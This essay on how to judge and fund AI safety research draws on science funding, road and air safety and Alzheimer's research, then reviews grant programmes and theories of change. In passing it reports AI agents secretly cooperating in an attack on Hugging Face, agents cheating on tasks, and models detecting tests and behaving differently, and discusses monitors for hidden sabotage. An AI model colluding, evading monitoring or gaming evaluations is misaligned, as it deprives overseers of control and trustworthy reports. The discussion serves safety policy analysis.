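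Those estimates come from small differences between research areas, whereas AI safety's whole budget may soon jump. The NIH's budget jumped this way between 1998 and 2003, rising from about $14 billion to $27 billion, or by 66 percent after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. Growth then slowed to 3 percent in 2004 and had stopped by 2006, and by 2007 the budget had lost nearly 11 percent of its real value. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) used the episode as a warning for other sciences.

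The table covers the NIH's main type of grant for individual scientists.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Awards | 6,266 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate, previously funded scientists | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |
| Success rate, first-time applicants | 21.3% | 20.5% | 14.7% |

In 2006 the NIH made fewer of these awards than in 1998, although its budget was almost twice as large in dollars. Grants had become bigger, and the NIH was still paying for those it had awarded during the boom. More scientists were also applying, and those who were turned down applied again.

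Young researchers suffered most. Laboratories had hired many more postdocs, who do much of the practical work, but the number of scientists running laboratories barely changed. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s went on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30 percent of the larger group in the 2000s to find positions in academic research.

Freeman and Van Reenen also found no clear evidence that the doubling had increased scientific output. Biomedical publications from the United States grew at a steady rate after 1999, and biology and medicine did not gain a larger share of American scientific articles. An earlier study by Jacob and Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won NIH grants with those who narrowly missed them, and found that winning had only a small effect on how much they published. The Long-Term Future Fund could make the same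 comparison among its own applicants. However, publication counts ignore quality, and Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the extra money. Most scientists they describe believed that the money had sped up discovery.

A simple model explains why a sudden increase is wasteful. If a fraction d of researchers leave each year, then

researchers this year = new entrants + (1 − d) × researchers last year

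Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and loses 10 percent a year (the numbers are invented). It needs 100 new people a year to stay the same size. To reach 1,500 in a single year, it must recruit 600, but after that it needs only 150 a year, so most of the openings for newcomers disappear. If it instead grows by 100 a year for five years, it never needs more than 240 recruits in a year. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that disruption rises faster than the rate of growth. If disruption rises with the square of the number of researchers added each year, the single jump causes five times as much as the five equal steps combined.

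Freeman and Van Reenen therefore recommend gradual growth. But their model leaves out deadlines, and a donor who expects dangerous AI systems within five years may reasonably accept a lot of waste to get results in time. Such a donor can still avoid part of the NIH's trouble. Congress sets the NIH's budget every year, but a foundation can save money during a boom and use it to support its grantees afterwards.

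### The cost of changing subject

A growing field also has to attract people who work on something else. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied what it takes to get biomedical scientists to change direction. The NIH sometimes invites proposals on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and sets aside $2 million to $3 million for them. Myers scored how closely each topic matched a scientist's earlier publications, giving shared terms more weight if they were rare. He then modelled who applied, accounting for the money on offer and the likely number of rivals. Scientists who apply despite a poor match show how much money is enough to make the change worthwhile.

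Myers found that it took a fourfold increase in expected funding to move a scientist's next project by one standard deviation. An early abstract, which appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put that increase at $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small change in topic. The appendix gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. For that virologist, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and working on a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV.

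Scientists responded to money, but their familiarity with the topic mattered much more. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that the effect of being among the 1 percent of scientists closest to a topic was about 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), a summary of his research, Myers compared applicants who won funding with equally good applicants who lost because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and closer to the requested topic, but both effects faded after four to five years.

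Myers also found that targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for these extra costs.

Changing research subject is probably cheaper in AI than in fields such as biology. A biologist may need new equipment, and single items often cost more than $100,000, while a machine-learning researcher who moves into safety can keep using similar computers and methods. The rapid growth in safety papers since 2021, much of it without safety grants, also suggests that many people moved easily. But a call for proposals most easily attracts researchers already doing similar work, so a funder could receive hundreds of applications and change very little about what researchers work on.

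### Are later results harder to get?

A field can grow smoothly, attract the right people and still get less from each of them over time. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, write the growth that research produces as

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then, so research productivity has fallen to less than an eighteenth of what it was. They found declines in farming and medicine too. In cancer research, where they measured years of life saved, productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell.

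Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether chip researchers' productivity should be measured by doublings in the number of transistors on a chip. A doubling in the early 1970s added a few thousand transistors, while a doubling today adds billions. Measured by transistors added, researchers would appear to have become enormously more productive.

For a risk, the choice of unit has the opposite effect. Halving a 10 percent risk removes 5 percentage points, and halving it again removes only 2.5. Even if safety researchers could keep halving the risk with the same effort, each halving would prevent less harm than the one before.

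The chip result compares different decades, so it doesn't show how much more progress a doubled budget would have produced in any one year. AI safety is also a young field, and could be in a phase like cancer research before the mid-1980s, when returns were rising. To find out, researchers would need a measure of safety to use as the outcome.

### Seat belts and road deaths

American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. The yearly total fell much less, from about 51,000 to 41,000, because people drove more than three times as far. Research and regulation can't explain all of the decline in the death rate. The rate had already fallen from about 7 to 5 during the 1950s, before the federal government set safety standards for cars.

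The seat belt is an example of research that needed a law to have its full effect. Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed the modern three-point belt in 1959, and Volvo let its rivals use the patent. From 1968 the United States required lap and shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars, but in the early 1980s only about 14 percent of Americans wore them. New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear seat belts in 1984, most other states followed, and by 2023 about 92 percent of front-seat occupants wore them.

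The federal road safety agency estimates that a belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a crash by about 45 percent. If belted and unbelted people have similar crashes, the average reduction is

0.14 × 45% ≈ 6% in the early 1980s
0.92 × 45% ≈ 41% in 2023

Bohlin's design was already more than twenty years old at the earlier date. Most of the later gain came from laws, enforcement and changing habits, and a 1980 evaluation of his work would have missed that gain.

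Road safety researchers can estimate how many lives safety technology has saved because they have detailed crash data. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has recorded every fatal crash on American public roads since 1975. Charles Kahane, a statistician at the agency, used crash records in 2015 to estimate that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. He calculated how many more people would have died in each year's crashes if the cars had lacked each device. His method assumes that people would have driven the same way without the devices.

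### The Peltzman effect

The economist Sam Peltzman had challenged that assumption in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). A driver who feels safer may go faster or pay less attention. Peltzman fitted an equation to death rates from before the federal standards, using factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the share of young drivers, and projected it to 1972. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the new devices. He found that actual deaths roughly matched his projection, so the devices seemed to have saved no lives overall. Fewer car occupants had died, but more pedestrians had died and there were more non-fatal accidents, as one would expect if drivers were taking more risks.

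The result depends heavily on the projection, and many cars on the road in those years were too old to have the devices. In 1984 Robert Crandall and John Graham repeated the analysis with more years of data. They found some evidence of riskier driving, but the protection from the devices was much larger. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) used differences in when American states passed seat belt laws to estimate the effect of wearing belts. They found that belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had claimed. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, which should have risen if belted drivers had become careless, did not increase significantly.

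Drivers probably cancel out some of the benefit of some devices, but far from all of it. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who worries that better safeguards lead AI developers to release riskier models. But developers could offset more of the benefit than drivers do, because they know their safeguards well, whereas drivers hardly notice a stronger steering column. Drivers also have more reason to be careful, since they may die from the risks they take.

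### Air crashes and the rules that followed

Air safety has improved even more than road safety. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimated that a passenger's risk of dying per boarding worldwide fell from one in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a drop by a factor of about 39.

Accident investigations supplied much of the knowledge. After two Comet jets broke up in the air in 1954, British engineers put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to imitate flights. The cabin eventually tore open from metal fatigue, and manufacturers changed how they designed and tested aircraft.

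Some accidents also led regulators to require existing inventions. In December 1974, a TWA airliner in working order flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Don Bateman, an engineer at an equipment maker, had already developed an alarm that warned pilots when they were too close to the ground. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then required such alarms on large airliners. The early alarm measured only the height above the ground directly below, so it gave little warning of a steep slope ahead. In 1995, an American Airlines jet hit a mountain in Colombia seconds after its alarm sounded, and 159 people died. Bateman's team developed a version that compared the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain, and the FAA required that too.

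The number of lives the first alarm saved also depended on the regulator and on the investigators who established why working aircraft were crashing, so a philanthropist who had paid for the alarm could have claimed only a share of the credit. Better engines, radar and training also reduced accidents in the same decades, so nobody can work out from the 39-fold improvement how many more accidents another dollar of research would have prevented.

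The aviation safety system can also fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing. The FAA did not ground the model until after the second crash.

### Thirty years of the amyloid hypothesis

Alzheimer's research is a less encouraging comparison. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out the amyloid hypothesis, the idea that the build-up of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta in the brain starts the damage that leads to dementia. They had good reasons, including that some families with early Alzheimer's carry mutations in the gene for the protein that amyloid comes from. Drug companies therefore looked for ways to block amyloid or clear it.

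For decades, the focus on amyloid in Alzheimer's research did patients little good. A follow-up study published in 2008 found that some patients given an early vaccine had almost no amyloid plaques left when they died but had still developed severe dementia. In a later trial of 2,129 people with mild disease, the antibody solanezumab did not significantly slow decline. Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues calculated that 99.6 percent of attempts to develop an Alzheimer's drug between 2002 and 2012 had failed. They later estimated that companies had spent $42.5 billion on clinical development since 1995, a figure that includes drugs with other targets. Researchers with other theories complained that amyloid's dominance had made it hard for them to get grants.

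Then in 2022 the antibody lecanemab succeeded in a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's. Over 18 months, patients on the drug worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, 27 percent less than the 1.66 points for patients on a placebo. If people decline at a steady rate, the treated patients were as impaired after 18 months as the others were after about 13. Doctors still disagree about whether a difference of 0.45 points is large enough for patients to notice. Scans showed brain swelling in 12.6 percent of treated patients, compared with 1.7 percent of those on the placebo. A second antibody, donanemab, also slowed decline in a trial reported in 2023.

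A reviewer could have called the amyloid programme an expensive mistake in 2015 but would have had to call it a modest success by 2023. Researchers also learned from the failed trials that some participants had no amyloid in their brains, so later trials checked for it first. Judging what other theories of Alzheimer's would have achieved with some of the money is much harder. A funder deciding whether to give up on interpretability has the same difficulty, with much less data.

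The case also shows the risk of relying on proxies. Amyloid was easy to measure and plausibly linked to the disease, yet for years drugs could reduce it without helping patients. Researchers discovered this because regulators normally expected trials to track patients' memory and daily functioning. In 2021 the Food and Drug Administration approved another antibody, aducanumab, largely because it cleared amyloid, although its two main trials had conflicting results. Its maker abandoned the drug in 2024.

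### Which of these conditions hold for AI safety

AI systems often fail in minor ways. Testers can count jailbreaks and cases of agents cheating on tasks, and count again after developers try a fix. For these problems, AI safety is fairly similar to road safety, where agencies count crashes. But AI safety has no such record for catastrophes, and researchers can't build one by waiting for catastrophes to happen.

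Fatal plane crashes eventually became too rare for aviation to learn from them alone. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which cannot fine them or take away their licences. A similar system for AI might have drawn attention to the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Such reports would probably be more useful for preventing similar break-ins than for controlling AI systems much more capable than their supervisors.

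AI safety researchers also study something that keeps changing. Developers replace their models every few months, and a safeguard for one may not work on the next. By contrast, a seat belt designed in 1959 still works because the human body has not changed, and metal fatigue follows the same laws in a new aircraft as in a Comet. Some AI models also apparently detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which the Comet in the tank could not do. Studying something stable does not guarantee quick results, though. Alzheimer's researchers had an unchanging disease, billions of dollars and trials that could measure decline within 18 months, and they still needed thirty years to slow the disease slightly.

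Governments have only some of the power they would need to require adoption. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, the federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments and has no equivalent of the FAA's power to ground an aircraft. A regulator with that power would also need something specific to require. The FAA could order airlines to install Bateman's alarm because it already existed and pilots could test it. Researchers may be close to having something comparable for several everyday failures of AI models, but they have nothing like it for a system that its developers can no longer control.

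## What a credible case for spending would have to show

Nobody can identify a catastrophe that a grant prevented, so a funder who claims that a grant will make AI safer has to argue for each step from the spending to the outcome. Funders call this argument a theory of change, and it includes the assumption behind each step. A funder can check some of those assumptions within a year or two, even if it can't check the last one.

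### The parts of a theory of change

A complete theory of change has seven parts. The table fills them in for a hypothetical $100 million programme to detect AI agents that secretly cooperate, as some of OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

| Part | What the funder has to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Which harm it wants to prevent, and how that harm would arise | Agents working inside a frontier developer cooperate to switch off its monitoring |
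| Result | What the money will produce | A monitor that catches secret cooperation in tests its makers have not seen |
| Timing | Why the result would not arrive in time anyway | No developer has a team on the problem, and the danger may be three years away |
| Durability | Evidence that the result will hold for more capable models | The method worked on three successive generations of models |
| Adoption | Who has to use the result, and why they would | Developers, because the monitor costs them less than another break-in |
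| Reactions | Why other people's responses won't cancel the benefit | Developers agree to keep their existing safeguards |
| Stopping | A milestone, and what would end the funding | The funder stops if the monitor misses half of the planted cases after 18 months |

A failure in any one of the first six parts can eliminate the benefit. For example, even a perfect monitor prevents no break-ins if no developer runs it. The entries in the example also differ in how well they are supported. Anyone could repeat the tests behind the durability claim, but the claim about reactions rests on a promise that might not be kept. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly did not receive all the computing power the company had promised it.

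A funder who wants to double a budget has to state these things about the extra projects rather than the field's best ones. Suppose researchers produce 100 usable methods a year and developers have enough staff to adopt 40 of them. If doubled spending yields 200 methods and developers still adopt 40, the adoption rate falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The extra money then buys only the benefit of giving developers more methods to choose from.

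### Multiplying the chances

The following numbers for the invented programme are illustrative. It has a 0.3 chance of producing a method that works, including on the more capable models that matter. There is a 0.5 chance that the method is not redundant, meaning that nobody else would have produced it in time, and a 0.4 chance that developers adopt it. After companies and governments have reacted, 0.7 of the benefit remains. Multiplying these gives

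0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.042

If complete success would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, the programme's expected reduction is 0.042 × 0.5, or 0.021 points. That is 210 microdooms at about $480,000 each. None of the four numbers seems especially pessimistic, but multiplying them together cuts the expected benefit by nearly 96 percent.

A funder rarely knows any of these numbers well. If each of the four could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, their product could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.6561, a range of about 6,600-fold. The programme would then reduce risk by between 0.00005 and 0.33 percentage points. The product reaches those extremes only if all four numbers are very low or all four are very high. If the four are independent and every value in the range is equally likely, 90% of the products fall within a roughly 40-fold range.

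But the four are probably not independent, because developers are keenest to adopt the methods they would have built themselves. Suppose half of the successful methods have commercial value, and each of these has a 0.7 chance of being adopted but only a 0.1 chance of not being redundant. For the other half, the chances are 0.1 and 0.9. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.5, but only 8 percent of successful methods are both adopted and not redundant, compared with the 20 percent that multiplying the averages gives. This reduces the programme's benefit from 0.021 points to 0.0084.

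Research could narrow some of these ranges. A funder could ask developers which of its grantees' methods they had adopted, and which they had already been building. The answers might narrow adoption to between 0.3 and 0.5, and the chance of not being redundant to between 0.4 and 0.6, which would shrink the 6,600-fold range to about 200-fold. Publishing forecasts of which projects will succeed, and checking them against the results, could also narrow the range for the chance of success.

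The share that remains after others react is harder to estimate, because doing so requires knowing what companies would have done without the new method. The share can also be negative. If a false sense of security leads a developer to release a dangerous model early, the share might fall from 0.7 to −0.2, and the programme would add 0.006 points of risk. The 0.5 points of risk that complete success would remove may be impossible to measure. A funder can still use the calculation to compare two programmes aimed at the same risk, since an error in the 0.5 changes both results by the same proportion.

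### ARIA's plan for proofs of safety

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research, has published one of the most complete theories of change in the field. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme of that name has £59 million. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, its founding thesis, began with a weakness of ordinary testing. Testers ask a model a finite set of questions and estimate how often its answers are unsafe, but a user may ask something outside the set. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee of the form

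for every C in I, P(unsafe outcome given C) ≤ p

where I is the whole set of conditions that the system might plausibly meet and p is the highest risk that people will accept.

To get such a guarantee for an AI that balances a power grid, for example, AI models would first help engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a definition of harm. The AI models would then search for a proof that the grid-balancing AI stays within the limit. A program simple enough for people to verify would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it. Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper. The proof applies only to the mathematical model, so human auditors still have to notice any dangers that the model leaves out.

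Dalrymple's thesis covers most of the seven parts. The risk he identifies is that future "rogue AIs" will exploit humanity's weaknesses. He argues that the research would not happen otherwise because most people in the field considered safety guarantees impossible or impractical. To address adoption, he divides the work into three strands, each meant to answer an objection, such as that nobody would use a system proven safe while ordinary AI was available.

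Dalrymple also used a simplified game-theoretic model to address how rivals might react. In this model, countries and companies might all agree to use advanced AI only behind gatekeepers if this removed the danger within 15 years and still delivered more than 5 percent of the economic value of unrestricted AI. Both numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but readers can see from them what would have to be true. Dalrymple also warned that the machine-learning strand "would substantially facilitate AI misuse" if it succeeded, and planned to keep that work in a secure setting.

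The thesis describes demonstrations that would count as success, but no result that would end a strand, and ARIA soon needed one. It had planned to give £18 million to a single organisation for the machine-learning strand, and had already funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled the award because frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now expected "many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". In the worked example's terms, the chance that the work was not redundant had fallen sharply.

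The decision was partly luck. Dalrymple mentioned to colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" It had not occurred to Dalrymple that he could abandon the process so close to the deadline. ARIA deserves credit for stopping and for explaining why in public, which few funders do. If it had set a written condition, such as ending the strand once general-purpose models could pass a particular test of formal proof, it might have stopped before the teams wrote their proposals.

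ARIA later also dropped its planned call for applications in areas such as energy and supply chains. It said progress in frontier AI had falsified a hypothesis behind that work, which was that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann also judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA moved the £18 million into software tools for writing and checking proofs, and Ammann later replaced Dalrymple as director. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

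The latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* will produce evidence much sooner, because teams work in eight-week cycles and a separate partner attacks each system they claim to have verified. Formally verified software has withstood sustained attack before, in an American military programme, even on a manned helicopter. However, the programme's claim is now narrower as well as easier to test. A verified firewall would hinder a rogue AI along with any other attacker, but it would not stop a developer from losing control of its own model.

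Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030", which matters because the tools rely on AI agents to do most of the work. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will train their next models on the toolkit's problems. This route to adoption may also advance AI capabilities, since the training would make the models better at formal reasoning in general as well as at proving things safe.

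### Calls for proposals

A programme like ARIA's can have a single theory of change, but a funder that invites hundreds of proposals has to decide how much of the case for spending to make itself and how much to require from applicants.

Open Philanthropy made most of the case for spending itself in its 2025 call for technical research. It listed 21 research areas and described two situations it worried about. In one, companies and governments deploy agents about as capable as people, and some of those agents develop goals of their own. In the other, AI goes far beyond human ability and the techniques that controlled earlier systems stop working. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy said only that it might ask them to explain how their proposals related to these concerns.

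In its call, Open Philanthropy made a strong case about the risk and was candid about durability. It was far from confident that any existing technique would still work on much more capable systems. It admitted that basic research often takes years or decades to become useful, and gave three ways it might still arrive in time: slow progress in AI, a deliberate slowdown, or AI assistants that speed up the research. A reader who thinks all three are unlikely knows which part of the case to reject. Open Philanthropy said much less about adoption. It also admitted that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew, so an area's absence was poor evidence that it didn't matter.

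In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new safety organisations. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says founders need "a compelling theory of change", but warns that the outcome they want, an avoided catastrophe, is "nearly impossible to measure". It also advises them to talk to people already working on a problem before starting something new, which should at least show them whether their project is redundant.

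Coefficient Giving, the funder, claims in *Project Tailwind* that the new organisations are needed, and describes basic problems that no one is responsible for. Its *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* adds that funders don't receive promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. This is fairly good evidence that the projects would not otherwise happen soon, because a funder sees what people apply for. It doesn't show that the projects would work, or that anyone would use the results.

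Coefficient will have less time to check what founders tell it. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025 and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. To spend this quickly, it shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved one grant, $10 million for an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation.

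Speed can be worth some lost accuracy. If a long investigation would raise a project's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.35, but the delay would cut its chance of making a difference in time from 0.5 to 0.4, the product of the two chances would fall from 0.15 to 0.14, so the funder should skip the investigation. Coefficient makes a similar argument when it says that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more than money in two years. Whether Coefficient's own trade-off favours speed depends on how many weak grants it used to catch through longer investigations. It could find out by going back to a random sample of its fast grants and investigating them more slowly.

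The British government's Alignment Project helps applicants make this case. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which runs the project, received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Institute staff helped shortlisted applicants sharpen their theories of change before expert reviewers judged the full proposals. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* frames the risk as two questions: how to prevent AI systems from endangering collective security even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. The Alignment Project also says it deliberately chose areas that the safety community underrates, which is a claim that its money is not redundant.

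One of the 60 projects shows how much of the chain a good proposal can cover. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a new way of adjusting a model during training, designed to make the likely end results follow a known probability distribution. They will test whether it works at a meaningful scale, and then whether the extra predictability lets them steer training towards better-aligned models. Because either test could fail, both are useful milestones. They will also examine whether a technical change can speed up training and improve performance. If it can, developers will have a strong reason to adopt the method, but safety donors will also have helped them build more capable models.

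UK AISI has an unusually good opportunity to learn what its funding achieved. The 41 shortlisted applicants it turned down had passed the same first assessment as the 60 it funded, so comparing the two groups after three years would be rough but informative. The programme may not continue, however. When UK AISI announced the 60 projects, it promised another round in the summer of 2026, but it later said in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It expects to offer other academic grants.

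### Resolution's $160 million

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will use AI to speed up rigorous research on alignment. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that AI developers are racing ahead with more resources than academics and nonprofits have, and that frontier models can now help with difficult theory. These are reasons for the grant's size and timing. Resolution thinks superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might arrive within a few years.

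Of the $160 million, $108 million is a base grant and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Those conditions help Coefficient avoid giving a new organisation more money than it can use, but they don't depend on research results. Resolution could meet them by recruiting excellent people and running many experiments, and still learn nothing that makes AI safer.

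Coefficient may have had good reasons for this. A research director can't offer permanent jobs if the funding depends on a theorem turning out to be true. But part of the funding could still depend on results. In one hypothetical arrangement, Coefficient would release part of the $52 million once outside experts agreed that Resolution's semiautomated methods had produced a correct and important result that the experts hadn't known how to obtain.

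Resolution's stated aim also makes failure hard to identify. It hopes to speed up progress towards alignment that people can trust more, "or to find evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard". Unless it states what would count as such an obstacle, it could describe almost any three years of work as either progress or the discovery of an obstacle. Finding an obstacle could be extremely valuable if it persuaded developers to slow down or governments to intervene, but a proof that a method can't work reduces no risk while companies keep using the method.

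FAR.AI, which announced more than $30 million in funding commitments in January 2026, has a similar difficulty. It says in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it aims to achieve "3-5 major technical breakthroughs" by 2028, but nobody has defined what counts as a breakthrough. Its plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 is much easier to check, but the number of researchers is an input to research and doesn't measure its results.

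### What a safety company's revenue proves

Goodfire, Conjecture and other companies have raised money from investors for work they describe as AI safety. They measure success partly by revenue, which seems to give them a way to tell whether anyone values their work, something nonprofits lack. But Coefficient Giving warns founders that a company's revenue "won't necessarily track the impact you care about".

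Suppose a company sells software that stops AI agents from deleting customers' files by mistake, and its revenue grows from $10 million to $40 million in a year. The growth shows that customers want reliable agents and believe the product helps. It is very weak evidence about whether the software would catch an agent that was hiding its actions from a frontier developer, which is the case that matters to a funder worried about catastrophe. Revenue would have grown just as fast if the software were useless against such an agent, as long as the customers' agents weren't hiding anything.

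Revenue is good evidence of adoption, which is often the weakest part of a nonprofit's case, because customers who pay every month are probably using the product. But it also weakens the claim that the work needs a donor, since a profitable market would attract other companies. This may be why Coefficient wants Tailwind's founders to pursue social good that markets won't provide. Coefficient will consider for-profit companies if they are public-benefit corporations, whose charters commit them to a social purpose as well as profit, and if the work has a charitable purpose.

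Such a company could make a better case by supporting two claims separately. Sales figures would support the claim that customers use the product. To support the claim that the product reduces catastrophic risk, the company could hire an outside team to hide sabotage in an agent's work, then publish how often the product caught it. It could also report how much it spends on features that no customer has asked for. If it spends almost nothing on them, investors are paying for a reliability business that may or may not reduce catastrophic risk as a by-product.

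### Paying for results

A funder can write some of a theory of change into the terms of the money. Existing programmes do this in different ways.

| Programme | How the money arrives | What releases the next part |
|---|---|---|
| Project Tailwind | $200,000–$2 million, then $2–20 million, then $20 million to more than $200 million | Coefficient's view of progress |
| Resolution | $108 million, then up to $52 million | Hiring and computing needs |
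| Alignment Project | Monthly, after the researchers have spent it | Reports on milestones |
| ARIA's cancelled strand | Up to five teams funded to write proposals, then £18 million for one | ARIA's choice of a winner |

Staged grants work well if the early results help predict the final one. If the funder pays for the whole $100 million programme at once, with a 0.3 chance of success, each success costs $333 million on average. Suppose instead that the first $10 million pays for a trial that 90 percent of sound projects and 40 percent of unsound ones pass, and the funder continues only after a pass. The funder then continues 55 percent of the time and spends $59.5 million on average for a 0.27 chance of success, so each success costs about $220 million. But if sound and unsound projects both pass 55 percent of the time, each success costs about $361 million, which is more than without the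 trial.

Tailwind's stages leave that choice to Coefficient's judgement. A founder can apply for the next stage within three months if the work is going well, which suits a young organisation but is very little time to learn whether a safety method works. The Alignment Project is stricter. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, payment depends on milestone reports and normally comes only after the work is done. That limits the money at risk, but a small nonprofit without savings may be unable to pay its staff while it waits, so UK AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

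A prize shifts the risk of failure to the researchers, because the funder pays only for success. It needs a rule for choosing a winner, and it attracts only those who can afford to lose. A team with a 20 percent chance of winning $10 million has an expected payout of $2 million, so it should stay out if the work would cost more than that. Open Philanthropy's list of other funders in 2025 included SafeBench, a competition run by the Center for AI Safety, and a UK AISI bounty for new ways to test models. Judges can inspect a test fairly easily, but a prize for solving alignment would require them to recognise a solution. A prize for a benchmark score would reward tricks that raise scores without making models safer.

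Independent replication addresses a different weakness, that researchers judge their own work. Suppose that 30 percent of the methods that grantees report as successful work. If a second team's trial confirms 90 percent of the methods that work and 20 percent of those that don't, a confirmed method has a 66 percent chance of working. A funder could reserve a tenth of a grant for the second team and withhold the last payment until that team reports. It could also require the trial to use a model that didn't exist when the grant began, which would also test durability. ARIA's attacking partner has a similar role.

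Safety cases give a developer a financial stake in the results of safety research. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed making one a condition for continuing to train a model. A developer might claim, for example, that a model in training can't secretly sabotage the company. It could support this by arguing that the model is bad at deception, that the monitoring would catch an attempt, and that the model has no access to critical systems. If the developer lacked evidence that the monitoring works, a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars might have to wait. The developer would then have a strong reason to pay for the missing research, or to adopt a method that a donor had already paid for.

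UK AISI uses the same idea to choose research. Its alignment team sketches safety cases for promising methods, looks for the steps that nobody can yet support, and tries to turn them into well-defined problems for mathematicians and computer scientists. A researcher who solves one of these problems knows which argument the solution belongs to. But a sketch can make the gaps look more manageable than they are, and UK AISI says that "No known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI", meaning once AI reaches roughly human-level general ability.

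The value of a required safety case depends on the people who judge it. A developer that loses money every day training is paused will want a quick approval, and reviewers who see only the company's evidence may not know what is missing. Automated research could also produce persuasive but unsound arguments faster than anyone can check them. An outside evaluator with the power to reject the safety case would help, provided the developer can't replace the evaluator after a rejection.

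### The argument for funding hits

Many funders would object that the best research could never have met these requirements. Since 2016, Open Philanthropy has used the term "hits-based giving" for an approach in which most grants may fail, as long as a few succeed well enough to justify the rest. Venture investors work this way. On this view, exploratory researchers can't state their results in advance, because the purpose of their work is to find out what results are possible. Requiring milestones therefore tends to attract proposals for safe, minor projects.

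Two hypothetical proposals for the same amount of money illustrate the problem. A careful team has a 90% chance of improving a known safeguard and lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. A mathematician with a strange idea has a 2% chance of lowering it by 0.5 percentage points. The mathematician's expected benefit is 0.01 percentage points, about 11 times the team's 0.0009. But the team can fill in all seven parts of the table, while the mathematician may struggle with every part after the risk.

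The 2025 call gives this worry some support. Open Philanthropy set an especially high bar for some topics, including new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, even though it thought all current approaches might fall short. It describes itself as willing to fail but was still more cautious about the most unusual proposals, perhaps because its staff found them hardest to judge.

But a large enough imagined benefit can make almost any grant look worthwhile. If the mathematician's real chance of success is 0.1 percent instead of 2 percent, the expected benefit falls to 0.0005 points and the careful team becomes the better choice. People are bad at telling those two probabilities apart, and the applicant has a strong incentive to believe the higher one. Investors eventually correct such errors because they can see which companies made money. An AI safety funder may never see which of its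 grants prevented anything, so it could go decades without a single success and still believe in its method.

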